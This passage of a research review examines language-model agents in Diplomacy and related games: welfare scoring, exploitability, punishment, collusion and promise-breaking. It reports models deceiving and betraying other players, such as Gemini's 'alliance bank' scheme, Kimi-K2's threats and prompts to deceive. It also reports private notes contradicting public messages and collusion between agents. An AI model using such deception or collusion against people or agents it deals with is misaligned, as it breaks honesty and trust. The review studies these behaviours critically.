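The smallest model scored zero because it could not produce valid actions. The strategic planning score includes a player's supply centres and welfare score in Diplomacy and its results in StarCraft II, Civilization and Stratego. The team collaboration score combines the length and stability of alliances in Diplomacy with measures from Werewolf. Team collaboration was the lowest of the three scores for every model that could play, but one cannot tell from the total which game lowered it.

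Social reasoning would be the most interesting score here because it includes a betrayal rate, which is a player's acts of betrayal divided by all its relevant actions. But Tang and colleagues don't define an act of betrayal or say whether the relevant actions are only diplomatic ones or all moves in the game. Their formula also adds every measure with a positive weight, so, taken literally, it gives a model a higher social reasoning score for betraying its allies more often. They may have reversed the scale in their calculations, but even if they did, GPT-4o's score of 83.3 is not evidence that it kept its promises.

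The individual games are more informative. In one, Turkey agreed a pact with Austria and then disbanded an army in each of the first two winters. From 1904 the other powers were building units, but Turkey still reasoned about disbanding to gain points. Tang and colleagues see this as a failure of memory, with the model sticking to an old plan and overlooking what its neighbours were doing. They take the rise in Turkey's score, from 3 to 4 in the winter of 1903 and later to 6, as a sign that it kept disbanding.

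Turkey's score doesn't prove that it was too trusting, though it may well have been. After the second winter, Turkey had three centres and one unit, and it had just earned two points. If nothing had changed, it would have earned two more in 1903, or more than two if it had disbanded its last unit. It earned only one, so it must have built a unit or lost a centre. Because Welfare Points accumulate, a player's total can rise even after the player stops disarming.

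In another game, a model playing Germany was less trusting than GPT-4 had been in 2023. After Russia became aggressive in 1904 and took Budapest, Germany reasoned that it could no longer disarm completely. It discussed with Austria, England and France how to rebuild their forces and retake the city. Early disarmament depends on this kind of joint punishment. This is one player's plan in one game, and the published extract ends before anyone could carry it out, but it shows that a language model can think of retaliating under the welfare rule.

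A third game looks more like the 2023 example. By the autumn of 1903 the seven players had disbanded all but six of their units, and ten of the twelve neutral centres were still unclaimed. Germany had no units. That winter it decided to build two armies to preserve the balance of power, although no other player had more than one unit.

### Welfare Diplomacy in translation

The most recent published games come from a study of machine translation. In *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026) studied whether translation errors matter when people or programs have to work together. They had the publicly downloadable 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 play all seven powers. They ran five games for each set-up, and each game lasted four years with five rounds of messages per phase.

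In some games, all players wrote in the same language, which was English, German, French or Arabic. In 75 others, England, Italy, Russia and Turkey wrote in English, while Germany, France and Austria used one of the other languages. One of five models translated the messages between the two groups.

As in the 2023 experiment, players who shared a language reached higher Nash welfare when they could talk than when they played in silence. Welfare was also lower when players sent only meaningless messages, made up of a greeting and a random number, and Mohammed and colleagues conclude that the content of the messages matters. However, they took this baseline from the random policy of the 2023 experiment, which also chose its orders at random. If they kept that feature, the random orders may explain the low welfare. The comparison with silent games doesn't have this problem.

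Translation had little effect on welfare, which stayed fairly stable across languages and set-ups. It had more effect on failed orders and clashes over provinces. Translation tended to increase both with Arabic and French but reduced them with German, possibly because translation into English made the messages more formal.

Across 75 games, a translator turned "disarmament" into its opposite 46 times. In one case, a player who had hoped for welfare and disarmament that winter appeared to look forward to arming. Games with more of these errors had somewhat more failed orders (a correlation of 0.32) and more clashes (0.34), but the errors had almost no correlation with Nash welfare (−0.03). Perhaps the players received so many friendly messages that a single alarming one made no difference, or perhaps there were too few errors to affect the result, but the correlations alone can't show which.

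Gemma's players appear to have been more competent than the 2023 players. In the example that Mohammed and colleagues print, the seven powers owned 32 of the 34 centres by the first winter, all except Belgium and Bulgaria. Austria and Turkey had agreed on the first turn to divide the Balkans, with Serbia and Rumania going to Austria and Bulgaria and Greece to Turkey. In winter they told each other exactly how many units they would keep, and Turkey worked out that keeping three would earn it one point. These players took the free centres before they began to disarm, which is the right order. This is a single example, and a four-year game may help players focus, but it differs sharply from the earlier game in which France sailed away from Portugal.

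Neither of the later studies helps separate the effect of the rule from the effects of the wording or the model. Both kept the 2023 text about citizens' welfare, which Mohammed and colleagues also translated into German for their German-speaking players, and neither included games under the win rule. Gemma 4 is a recent model but not one of the frontier models of 2026, and a search in December 2026 found no published Welfare Diplomacy games played by those models. They may not be as trusting as GPT-4 was, since *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that frontier models readily break public promises out of self-interest in smaller games.

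## What happens when one player attacks the disarmed

GPT-4 did well in Welfare Diplomacy when it controlled every player. But players who never attack will do well together even if they could not cope with an attack. The programmed players used to set the ceiling for welfare are an extreme case, since they have no instructions for dealing with an invader. To test whether the peace was stable, Mukobi and colleagues replaced one or two of the peaceful players with attackers and measured how much the attackers gained.

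### How to measure exploitability

Let *uᵢ*(peace) be player *i*'s Welfare Points per year when the model under test fills all seven seats. Let *uᵢ*(*C* attacks) be its points per year when the members of a coalition *C*, which may have only one member, switch to an attacking strategy and everyone else plays as before. The model's exploitability is

*E* = max over *C* of min over *i* in *C* of [*uᵢ*(*C* attacks) − *uᵢ*(peace)]

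The calculation finds how much each attacker gains compared with peace, assigns each coalition the smallest gain among its members, and takes the largest of these values. The result is positive only if some coalition can attack and leave all its members better off than in peace.

The numbers in this table are invented. Every player earns 3 points a year in peace.

| Attackers | Points per year when attacking | Gains | Gain of the least successful member |
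|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 6.5 and 3.5 | 3.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B and D | 4.5 and 4 | 1.5 and 1 | 1 |

Exploitability is 2.5 for single attackers and 1 for pairs. A and C together gain 4 points, more than any other attackers, but they score lowest because C gains so little. The low score makes some sense in a game where players cannot trade points, since C has little reason to join the attack. But it also means that pairs can score lower than single attackers while doing more damage.

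Players are in a Nash equilibrium exactly when none of them can gain by changing strategy alone, which means that exploitability by single players is zero. Nobody can test every strategy on the full map, so Mukobi and colleagues built one kind of attacker and measured its gains. A clear gain would show that the peace was not an equilibrium. If this attacker had failed, a better one might still have succeeded.

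### The exploiter

Mukobi and colleagues call the attacker the exploiter. It starts as an ordinary GPT-4 player that makes pacts and disarms like the rest. It turns on the others once they have ten or fewer units between them, or after three years if that comes sooner. A neural network then chooses its orders. The network learned to play Standard Diplomacy without messages through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. When an exploiter holds more than ten centres, or when two years remain, GPT-4 takes over again, disbands the army and collects points. They had first tried prompting language models to attack, but this was much less effective.

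The experiments included single exploiters playing as England, France, Germany, Italy and Turkey, and five pairs of countries that do not border each other, such as England and Turkey. A single exploiter could profit from the other players' trust. Pairs conquered more of the map but scored lower, because they had to share it and the formula counts only the less successful partner. The paired exploiters were also not designed to work together. When exploiters filled all seven seats, they reached lower Nash welfare than peaceful GPT-4 players, so the strategy depends on having peaceful players to attack.

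The size of the gains is uncertain. Mukobi and colleagues played only one game for each set of exploiters and compared it with the average of five peaceful games. Choosing the best of five single games also tends to favour a lucky one. For models other than GPT-4, the exploiter uses GPT-4 in its first and last phases, so some of its advantage over a weaker model's self-play score may come from GPT-4 being better at taking neutral centres and disarming. They could have measured this effect by running a peaceful GPT-4 player in the same seat.

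### Players who went on trusting the attacker

Mukobi and colleagues print extracts from two games in which the exploiters did especially well. In one, the exploiter was Germany, which by the spring of 1905 had taken one of England's home centres and built three new units. England, which had no units left, wrote in its reasoning that it was heartening to see all the powers, including Germany, "prioritizing welfare and upholding non-aggression pacts". France, which kept its only unit in Marseilles, told Germany it was glad their peaceful coexistence was continuing.

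In the other game, France and Russia were the exploiters. In the autumn of 1905, French units stood next to Munich, an unoccupied German home centre. Germany noticed that France and Russia were moving aggressively, but it ordered all its units to hold as a sign of peace and trusted its alliances to counterbalance any attack. France took Munich that turn. A year later Russia captured the last of Turkey's centres, and Turkey still reasoned that it had maximised its Welfare Points by disbanding all its units.

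On the toy board, early disarmament is an equilibrium because the other players rearm and take back what an attacker has seized. GPT-4's players failed at every stage of this:

- **They did not defend themselves.** England still had home centres where it could have built units the winter before. Germany had units on the board but did not try to block the way into Munich.
- **They disarmed beside an aggressor.** The equilibrium requires the others to build in the first winter after an attack. In the winter of 1905, when Germany had taken home centres from both England and France, Austria described its aggression as worrying and then disbanded its only unit.
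- **They did not respond together.** Punishers have to agree on who builds and where each unit goes. After losing Budapest to Russia, Austria told Russia that they could continue their peaceful coexistence and urged everyone to disband more units.

A player far from the fighting might have a selfish reason to do nothing, since it loses a point each winter for every unit it builds. But this doesn't explain the behaviour of England or Turkey, which were losing their own centres. They also had the information they needed, because every player can see who owns each centre. They seem to have given more weight to the attackers' promises than to the attacks themselves.

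### Programs that punish broken agreements

Retaliation has worked in Standard Diplomacy, though with programs that negotiate in a simple code instead of ordinary language. Kramár and colleagues let some of their agreement-making programs break their word. Each turn, these programs simulate what would happen if their partners kept the agreement, then choose the move that looks best. They won two to three times as often as programs that always kept their agreements.

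The researchers tried two defences. One kind of program stops making agreements with anyone who has broken one. The other, a *sanctioning agent*, turns on the offender for the rest of the game. If *Vᵢ* is its own estimated chance of winning and *Vⱼ* is the offender's, it chooses moves that maximise

*Vᵢ* − *Vⱼ*

This is the opposite of a welfare term, because the offender's success now counts against the punisher. Refusing to deal with breakers reduced their advantage, and sanctioning them reduced it further. When sanctioning agents outnumbered breakers, each breaker won much less often than each sanctioning agent.

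Kramár and colleagues then tuned a more patient breaker against six sanctioning agents. This breaker keeps every agreement until the immediate gain from breaking one is large enough and the other players' ability to retaliate is small enough. The table shows its results with two kinds of agreement.

| | Agreements not to attack each other | Agreements on exact moves |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements it kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
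| Average turn when it broke one | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of those games, in turns | 101 | 110 |
| Share of those games it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| How much more often it won than a sanctioning agent, over all games | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The threat of sanctions therefore made this program almost entirely truthful but not trustworthy, because it kept its promises only until breaking them was worthwhile. Human players sometimes do the same.

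The patient breaker would probably attack sooner in Welfare Diplomacy. It waits until the others are too weak to respond, and players who disarm early are that weak years before the game ends. A punisher also gives up less under the win rule. Players there compete for a fixed prize, so a sanctioning agent that lowers the offender's chance of winning may raise its own. In Welfare Diplomacy, a punisher gives up points to keep its units, and may regain them only if it captures supply centers.

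Even under the win rule, the arrangement is not quite stable. When many players break agreements, sanctioning them puts an agent at a large disadvantage, so agents have a reason to leave it to others or to start breaking agreements themselves. Kramár and colleagues therefore call the arrangement only a near-equilibrium.

### Language models as punishers

Language models punish one another in simpler games, but often in ways that don't protect anyone. In public-goods games, groups of people tend to contribute more if they can pay to fine one another. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that four of the nine language models it compares contributed less when they had this option. Contributions fell most among the models that punished most, and the two models whose contributions did not change never paid for a fine.

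Poorly targeted fines may be part of the reason. In the same kind of game, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that models fined the wrong players, and not in retaliation for earlier fines. Some fined the most conspicuous contributor in the first round. However, the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, tended to fine players who gave little.

Unwillingness to punish on someone else's behalf does not seem to be the main obstacle. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) describes agents that could pay to punish selfish behaviour towards others. 64.8% punished when others could see the decision, compared with 48.9% in private. All of them punished when the prompt did not give each agent its own persona. Because the result depends so much on the prompt, it is weak evidence of how a model would behave in a long game.

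Agents may also not think of punishing one another when they design their own rules. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of agents discussed what rules to adopt in three environments. In 30 runs, they never proposed that an agent give up some of its own payoff to reduce an offender's. They did propose penalties, but only ones imposed by an overseer or the simulation. Welfare Diplomacy has no overseer or automatic penalties, so players would have to give up some of their own payoff to punish an offender.

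Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models to retaliate. In their main game, two players repeatedly divide ten coins. Each round, a coin is worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other, and neither can tell who values the coins more without asking the other. If both are honest and the player who values the coins more takes them all, each averages 50 a round. If both always claim all ten coins, each averages 27.5.

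The researchers trained copies of Qwen 2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, in three ways. Selfish models learned from their own reward, and welfare-maximisers learned from the sum of both players' rewards. Reciprocators learned through Advantage Alignment, which makes a model more inclined to help its partner when it has recently done well, and less inclined when it has done badly.

| First player | Second player | First player's average | Second player's average |
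|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Welfare-maximiser | Welfare-maximiser | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Welfare-maximiser | Selfish | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Reciprocator | Reciprocator | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Reciprocator | Selfish | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The welfare-maximisers cooperated almost perfectly with one another, but a selfish player could easily exploit them and earn almost three times as much as they did, so their cooperation was not stable in mixed groups. The reciprocators did a little worse among themselves, but selfish players gained very little by exploiting them. When Piche and colleagues trained a new selfish learner against a fixed reciprocator, it learned to cooperate. A similar learner trained against OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, learned to exploit that model, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock.

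Telling an untrained model to reciprocate worked in a repeated prisoner's dilemma but not in the coin game. Training did not always work either, since two of the eight runs produced greedy players. A more serious limitation is that the coin game has only two players, so the victim is also the punisher, and claiming more coins both defends it and punishes the other player. In Welfare Diplomacy, France may have to build an army because Germany has attacked England. None of these studies tests whether a language model can learn to arm itself in response to an attack on another player.

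### What safety costs in welfare

The reciprocators averaged 41.6 together while the welfare-maximisers averaged 49.9, which raises the question of whether players must always give up some welfare to be safe. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) studies this question with an *exploitability-welfare frontier*, which shows the highest total payoff players can reach for each limit on how much any single player can gain by departing from the plan.

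One example is a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 0.6 if they cooperate and 0.2 if they both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. When both defect, neither can gain by switching to cooperation alone, but together they get only 0.4, compared with 1.2 if both cooperate.

Suppose a coin toss decides each time which player defects and which cooperates. Each then averages 0.5, for a total of 1.0. A player who ignores the coin and always defects gets 1 half the time and 0.2 the other half, an average of 0.6. An exploitability of only 0.1 thus raises the total from 0.4 to 1.0. If both always cooperated, the total would reach 1.2, but a player could gain 0.4 by defecting, so the extra 0.3 of exploitability adds only 0.2 to the total. Liu and colleagues prove that the frontier never gets steeper, so each equal increase in exploitability adds at most as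 much welfare as the one before.

Some games have no such trade-off. In a *stag hunt*, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, and neither gains by leaving the hunt. The best outcome is an equilibrium, so the players can have full welfare with no exploitability. Early disarmament on the toy board is another example. The full map may also have an equilibrium of this kind, though this remains a conjecture. If it does, GPT-4's players were exploitable because they did not punish attackers, not because high welfare requires exploitability.

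This assumes the players can punish an attacker. On the toy board, players who could not organise a joint response might wait to disarm until year 9 of a ten-year game, when an attacker no longer has time to benefit. They would finish with 12 points each instead of 20. The ability to punish would therefore be worth eight points to each player, even if nobody had to use it.

Liu and colleagues judge a coalition by its members' average gain, assuming that they can share the proceeds. By that standard, A and C in the invented table score 2 instead of 0.5 and become the more dangerous pair. Liu and colleagues also prove that if coalitions are judged by their least successful member, as Mukobi and colleagues do, finding the plan that leaves coalitions the least to gain is NP-hard even in small games. No known method for finding it stays fast as the number of players grows.

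Neither measure takes outsiders into account. When both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma, they form a coalition that could gain 0.4 each by cooperating, without harming anyone. The formula treats this the same as two Diplomacy players plotting against a third.

### The same skills can serve a conspiracy

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) explains that cooperation at somebody else's expense is usually called collusion, especially if it is secret. To collude, players need much the same abilities as they need to keep the peace, such as negotiating in private, coordinating their moves and punishing partners who cheat.

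*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) defines collusion in terms of a *simple penal code*, a plan for everyone to follow and a punishment for each player who departs from it, designed so that nobody ever gains by departing. The arrangement is collusive if it also leaves a third party, such as the customers of two firms, worse off than in the equilibrium of a single round. A disarmament pact with credible punishments would work in much the same way as a price-fixing cartel, but it would count as collusive only if it harmed someone outside the agreement.

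Sivachandran and Paleja ran experiments with pairs of simple learning programs that set prices. On a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the profit of a monopoly, the programs reached 0.88 without being told to collude. The researchers then reduced a program's reward whenever its behaviour depended on whether its rival had undercut it. They also regularly gave it invented experiences in which it undercut its rival and went unpunished. Together, these measures lowered the score to 0.003. The penalty alone was only partly effective, and the invented experiences alone did very little.

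This is good for customers, but the same treatment would be disastrous for players who had disarmed, because they would learn not to respond to an attack and to expect no punishment for attacking. Sivachandran and Paleja point out that a designer can penalise only the harmful kinds of coordination by choosing which actions count as defection. The designer then has to know in advance which kinds are harmful. An outside authority could instead penalise collusion directly. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes pricing programs whose collusion fell sharply as such a penalty rose, but the authority would also have to recognise collusion.

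The sanctioning agents in Standard Diplomacy punish any partner who breaks an agreement, whatever the agreement was for. Agreements that specify exact moves can include a joint attack on a third player, and fear of sanctions would then help keep the attackers from betraying each other. On the toy board, A and B's distrust of each other was one of the few things that might have protected F from their plot. If both were sanctioning agents, F would lose some of that protection.

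Players could punish whoever captures a centre first instead of whoever breaks a promise. C, D and E could then defend F without helping A and B to conspire. But A and B could still use the threat of an attack to make F give up a centre, because they might never have to carry it out.

Mukobi and colleagues ask for a measurable way to tell cooperation from collusion. One could check whether an agreement leaves the players outside it worse off, but this requires a baseline. In many pricing games the competitive equilibrium is an obvious one, but the toy board has many equilibria, worth between 11 and 20 points to each player. If an agreement among the other five players left F with 15 points, F would be five points worse off than with disarmament in year 1 and four points better off than with waiting until year 10.

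## How language models ally and betray in games with one winner

Games with one winner are the natural comparison for Welfare Diplomacy, and researchers have watched language models play far more of them.

### Why alliances are hard to start as well as to keep

In 1950 the game theorists John Nash, Mel Hausner, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik designed a four-player game called So Long Sucker. Each player starts with seven chips of one colour and adds chips to piles on the table. When a chip lands on another of the same colour, the player of that colour captures the pile. Anyone who has to move but has no chips left is out, unless another player donates one. The last survivor wins. Players may make any agreements they like, but the rules don't enforce them.

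Two players who help each other can usually eliminate a player who has no allies, so everyone needs an ally. But only one player can win, so each of the last two survivors wants to betray the other first. A player who expects this has a reason to betray their ally even earlier.

Two players may fail to form an alliance even when both would gain from it. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, attribute this to an *alliance dilemma*, in which two players face a social dilemma once the others have settled on a strategy. Both would rather cooperate together than defect together, but each has a reason to defect. The reason may be greed, because exploiting a cooperator gives an even better result, or fear, because cooperating alone gives the worst one.

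Two of their games show the difference. In both, three players each choose heads or tails and compete for a prize, here 12 coins. In Matching, a player who differs from the other two gets nothing, and those two split the prize. In Odd One Out, a player who differs takes everything. In either game, if all three choose the same side, they share the prize equally. The table gives the payoffs when player C always plays heads.

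| Choices of A and B | Matching: A, B, C | Odd One Out: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Both tails | 6, 6, 0 | 0, 0, 12 |
| A tails, B heads | 0, 6, 6 | 12, 0, 0 |
| Both heads | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 |

In Matching, A and B should both play tails to shut C out. But if B plays tails, A gets 6 with either choice, and if B plays heads, A gets 4 with heads and nothing with tails. Any doubt about B is therefore a reason for A to play heads. In Odd One Out, A and B could take turns playing tails and average 6 each. But playing tails every time earns A 12 instead of 4 when B plays heads, and makes no difference to A when B plays tails. If both follow this reasoning, they both play tails and C collects the whole prize.

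In Matching, simple learning programs ended up copying C from every starting point except the perfect alliance. In Odd One Out, they drifted towards never copying C and earning nothing. Hughes and colleagues also generated 1,000 symmetric three-player games at random and found an alliance dilemma in 54% of them. Most of these dilemmas were mild, meaning the two players could do at least as well by taking turns to exploit each other as by cooperating.

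The researchers tried contracts as a remedy. In a toy model of economic competition, learners who could sign binding agreements formed alliances and did better than learners who could not. A contract removes the fear in Matching, because A can safely play tails once B has to do the same. C still loses whatever A and B gain. Neither Diplomacy nor So Long Sucker has binding contracts.

### Cicero won mostly by strategy

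In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy with people in ordinary English. A planning component picks its moves, and a language model writes messages to fit them. In an online league, Cicero scored more than twice its human opponents' average.

Wongkamjan and colleagues tested how much of Cicero's strength came from its messages. They had copies of Cicero fill all seven seats in 180 games, but let only three send messages. The most useful kind of message added about 0.2 supply centres to a player's total, too little to distinguish from no effect. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Meta's other program, Diplodocus, sent no messages. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), it repeatedly found strategies that experienced players would usually avoid, such as playing Germany as a naval power early in the game.

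Cicero also played 24 games with people and seems to have broken its word less often than they did. Software that compared messages with orders flagged a broken commitment in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, 1.2% of people's messages to Cicero and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. When the researchers checked a sample, only about half the flags were correct, so these small differences are only suggestive. When Cicero tried to persuade a person to change a planned move, it succeeded 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for people.

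People still suspected that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, twice the rate for messages from one another. By their own account, they also lied more to Cicero, in about 5% of their messages to it compared with 2% of their messages to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues think people did this because they believed Cicero doesn't hold grudges.

A copy of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, compared with about 14 expected by chance, since Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats. Most games stopped after seven game years, which rarely leaves time to reach 18 centres, so many of the winners were probably just in the lead when play ended. Still, Cicero hardly ever broke a promise and did well under a rule that rewards betrayal.

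### Which promises language models break

General-purpose language models appear to break their promises far more often, though the measure is different. In Duffy and colleagues' standard test, the model under study plays France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The game lasts until 1925 at most. Players receive prompts to expand aggressively, and the prompt for writing orders adds: "Control 18 supply centers. Nothing else will do."

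To track promises, the researchers took eight games from each of four models and had GPT-4o read France's messages. It marked anything that contained a commitment, including conditional offers and loose suggestions such as "Let's" or "We should", and sorted the promises into four types:

- **defence**, which covers non-aggression pacts and offers of protection
- **neutrality**, or staying out of a conflict
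- **offence**, or attacking somebody together
- **support**, or backing another player's units or position

If the first copy of GPT-4o found several possible promises, only the one it was most confident about counted. A second copy then compared that promise with France's next orders and counted it as broken if France attacked the other player, helped somebody else attack, or failed to do what it had offered. The table shows the percentage of promises each model broke.

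| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Offence | Support | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9 | 10.4 | 59.8 | 65.8 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3 | 34.1 | 25.3 | 62.3 | 74.4 | about 44 |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7 | 23.2 | 78.1 | 76.0 | about 46 |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3 | 29.9 | 61.6 | 71.8 | 51.2 |

(The overall figures for Qwen3 and Mistral-Small are averages weighted by how often each model made each type of promise.)

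All four models broke 60–78% of their promises to attack or give support, but kept more than half of their other promises. Duffy and colleagues think this suggests that the models understand the strategic drawbacks of keeping a promise. In their view, models promise neutrality because that promise is easy to keep, and break the promises that would most limit their freedom.

Another possible explanation is that a player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but has to write one particular order correctly to keep a promise of support. The game software rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders, and the models had particular trouble with support orders. The prompt lists the ways a player's own units can support one another, but the model has to work out how to support another player's units. Many of the smaller models also ordered more than half their units to hold. A player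 that orders every unit to hold keeps all its non-aggression pacts but breaks every promise to attack. Mistral-Small, which held with 58.9% of its orders before the researchers rewrote its prompt, broke the largest share of promises of both offence and support.

The method of judging may inflate the count further, because the second judge decides from the sender's own actions. Suppose France offers to support a German attack if Germany first leaves Belgium. If Germany stays and France withholds its support, the judge could still record a broken promise. Duffy and colleagues tested the reliability of GPT-4o by running it at three settings on 50 messages. The three runs agreed 84% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. This check measures how consistent GPT-4o is, but not whether an experienced Diplomacy player would agree with it.

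Broken pacts are better evidence of betrayal, because France usually has to order an attack to break one. The models differed most in how often they broke pacts. Kimi-K2 broke 49.3% of its promises of defence, and Gemini 2.5 Flash broke only 18.9%. Kimi-K2 also promised joint attacks much more often than the other models, but this explains little of its high rate, because it would still have broken about 48% of its promises if it had made each type as often as Gemini did.

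Models broke more promises to their immediate neighbours than to distant powers, though Duffy and colleagues give no figure for the difference. They point out that neighbours are natural allies early on and competitors later. Opportunity probably matters as well. France cannot reach Turkey for years, so it has little chance to break a pact with Turkey, while English, German and Italian provinces are within a move or two from the start. A fairer comparison would include only promises that France could have broken.

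In one game, Kimi-K2, playing France, clearly betrayed Italy. In the autumn of 1906, it threatened to invade unless Italy pulled back two armies. If Italy complied, France would move an army to Tuscany and discuss a demilitarised zone. Italy complied, and in the spring of 1908 France used the army in Tuscany to attack Rome. But when Kimi-K2 played Turkey against OpenAI's stronger o3, it gave up Constantinople for a ceasefire that o3 did not honour. It eventually agreed to disband its last unit and passed on intelligence about Italy. Duffy and colleagues suggest that Kimi-K2 adapts to the strength of its opponent. However, this comparison rests on only two games, and Kimi-K2 played a different country in each, so its position on the board could just as easily explain the difference.

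Victims may also be slow to see an attack coming. As a player gained centres, it increasingly rated the others as enemies, while they kept rating it closer to neutral. Claude Opus 4 was the exception, as its ratings of the others did not fall steeply as it gained centres.

### Reports about the strongest models

Product Hunt's *AI Diplomacy*, from the project's launch in 2025, gives a more dramatic account in which o3 won by lying and backstabbing, while Claude Opus 4 refused to betray anyone even when losing. Online posts from September 2026 say that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads at Diplomacy with little lying, but a search in December 2026 found no published games or data to support this.

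The 2025 benchmark by Duffy and colleagues scores players by how many years they survive and how many centres they hold at the end, with a bonus for winning early. With messages, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by only 0.65 points, well within the range of chance. Without messages, its lead grew to 3.1 points. If lying had been o3's main advantage, removing messages should have narrowed the gap. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations held it back because it was reluctant to take territory from its friends. Kimi-K2 may also have lost more without messages, since it could no longer make threats like the one it made to Italy.

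### Bargaining harder and lying more

Testing whether deceit helps a player win requires changing how much a player deceives while keeping everything else the same. O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Cooperate to Compete*, using a game they designed, loosely based on Risk. Four players fight over twelve territories, most of which belong to four regions. Each player has a secret objective of controlling two diagonally opposite regions, and the first to do so wins. Players see only the territories they own or border. On each turn, a player may open one private conversation and send up to two troops to help an opponent. Agreements are not binding.

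The researchers ran more than 1,100 games, which included over 16,000 private conversations. In 82 of the games, a student or staff member from their university played against three language models. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with models in every seat.

| Player | Games won | Agreements kept | Negotiations with a deceptive message |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.5% | 65.4% | unknown |
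| Mix of six models | 22.0% | 70.2% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.6% | 77.7% | 31.2% |

O'Neill and colleagues describe people as significantly less reliable partners than language models. Their figures support this only for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the gap between people and the mix of models could easily be chance. People also promised less, offering to send troops in about one in sixteen deals, compared with more than one in three for the mix of models.

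Gemini 3.1 Pro kept more of its agreements than the mix of models but also deceived more often. Both are possible because the researchers looked for deception by comparing a model's messages with its private reasoning, so hiding an objective counts even if the player does everything it promised. In one game, the player called Yellow hid from Blue that their objectives conflicted and formed alliances with both Blue and Green. Yellow then persuaded Blue to attack Green. When Blue later betrayed Yellow, Yellow pretended to forgive it, got more help from it and finally won by attacking it.

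The researchers next changed the prompt for the mix of models and compared results over 162 starting positions. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the change had no effect.

| Change | Games won | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| No negotiation allowed | 12.3% | 0.013 |
| Deal with only one opponent | 16.7% | 0.10 |
| None | 22.2% | – |
| Bargain more aggressively | 30.9% | 0.024 |
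| Seek more support from others | 30.9% | 0.041 |
| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% | 0.017 |

The instruction to deceive raised the share of negotiations with a deceptive message from 21.1% to 83.0%. The share of agreements that players kept fell much less, from 70.6% to 62.2%. The instruction also produced the highest win rate, but it won only three more games out of 162 than simply asking for better terms, so most of the benefit was available without any instruction to lie. None of the individual results would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for testing five changes at once, though it makes sense that players do badly when they cannot talk and well when they extract more from their partners.

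Players told to deal with a single opponent kept more of their agreements (77.0%), perhaps because a player with only one partner can't risk losing it. These players also seemed to win less often, which suggests that being free to change partners is an advantage in this game.

Deceit also worked because the other players, ordinary language models, were easy to deceive. They accepted about two thirds of deals without a counteroffer. Since each game has one winner, a player can win more often only if others win less often. If all four players had received the same instruction, their average win rate could not have exceeded 25%.

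### The alliance bank

In January 2026 a developer had four models (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B) play 162 games of So Long Sucker. In short games with three chips per player, GPT-OSS won 67% and Gemini 9%. In games with the full seven chips, Gemini won 90%.

Gemini's main deception was to offer to keep other players' chips safe in what it called an "alliance bank". It promised to return them once the board was clear, then announced that the bank had closed. The developer also found 107 cases in which a model's private notes contradicted what it told the others. This count misses deception by models that don't write notes, and GPT-OSS wrote none.

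In 16 games where Gemini played all four seats, the copies never mentioned the bank and instead referred 377 times to a "rotation protocol" for taking turns fairly. Each seat won about a quarter of the games. The developer concluded that Gemini exploits weaker players and cooperates with those it expects to reciprocate.

The even win rates don't support this, since copies of one player win about equally often however they play. The missing bank is more interesting, but copies of a model are likely to open with similar proposals, so rotation may have caught on because they all suggested it. Three of the four copies still had to lose. The developer also counted Gemini's remark that others were "hallucinating" as manipulation, although a person who tried the game found that Kimi K2 did misstate who held what.

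Behaviour changed between the two sets of games even though the scoring rule was the same and only the opponents were different. A model that is peaceful in self-play, as GPT-4 was in Welfare Diplomacy, may therefore behave quite differently towards opponents that are not copies of itself.

### What training on Diplomacy changes

Unlike Cicero, the general-purpose models in these experiments had no special training in the games they played. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied how learning from rewards changes a model's play by training Qwen3-235B on ten-phase games of Standard Diplomacy. The model earned one point for each supply centre it gained and lost one for each centre it lost, with a bonus of 0.2 for each centre above its starting number. It also earned 0.02 for every message it sent during a movement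 phase. Unlike the win rule, this scoring rewarded gaining centres whether or not any player was close to 18. Taking a centre from an ally earned as many points as taking one from an enemy.

The researchers used software to propose ways the model's play had changed during training. To test a proposal, they showed other language models two short extracts, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which was which. If the models guessed better when given the proposal, it probably described a real change.

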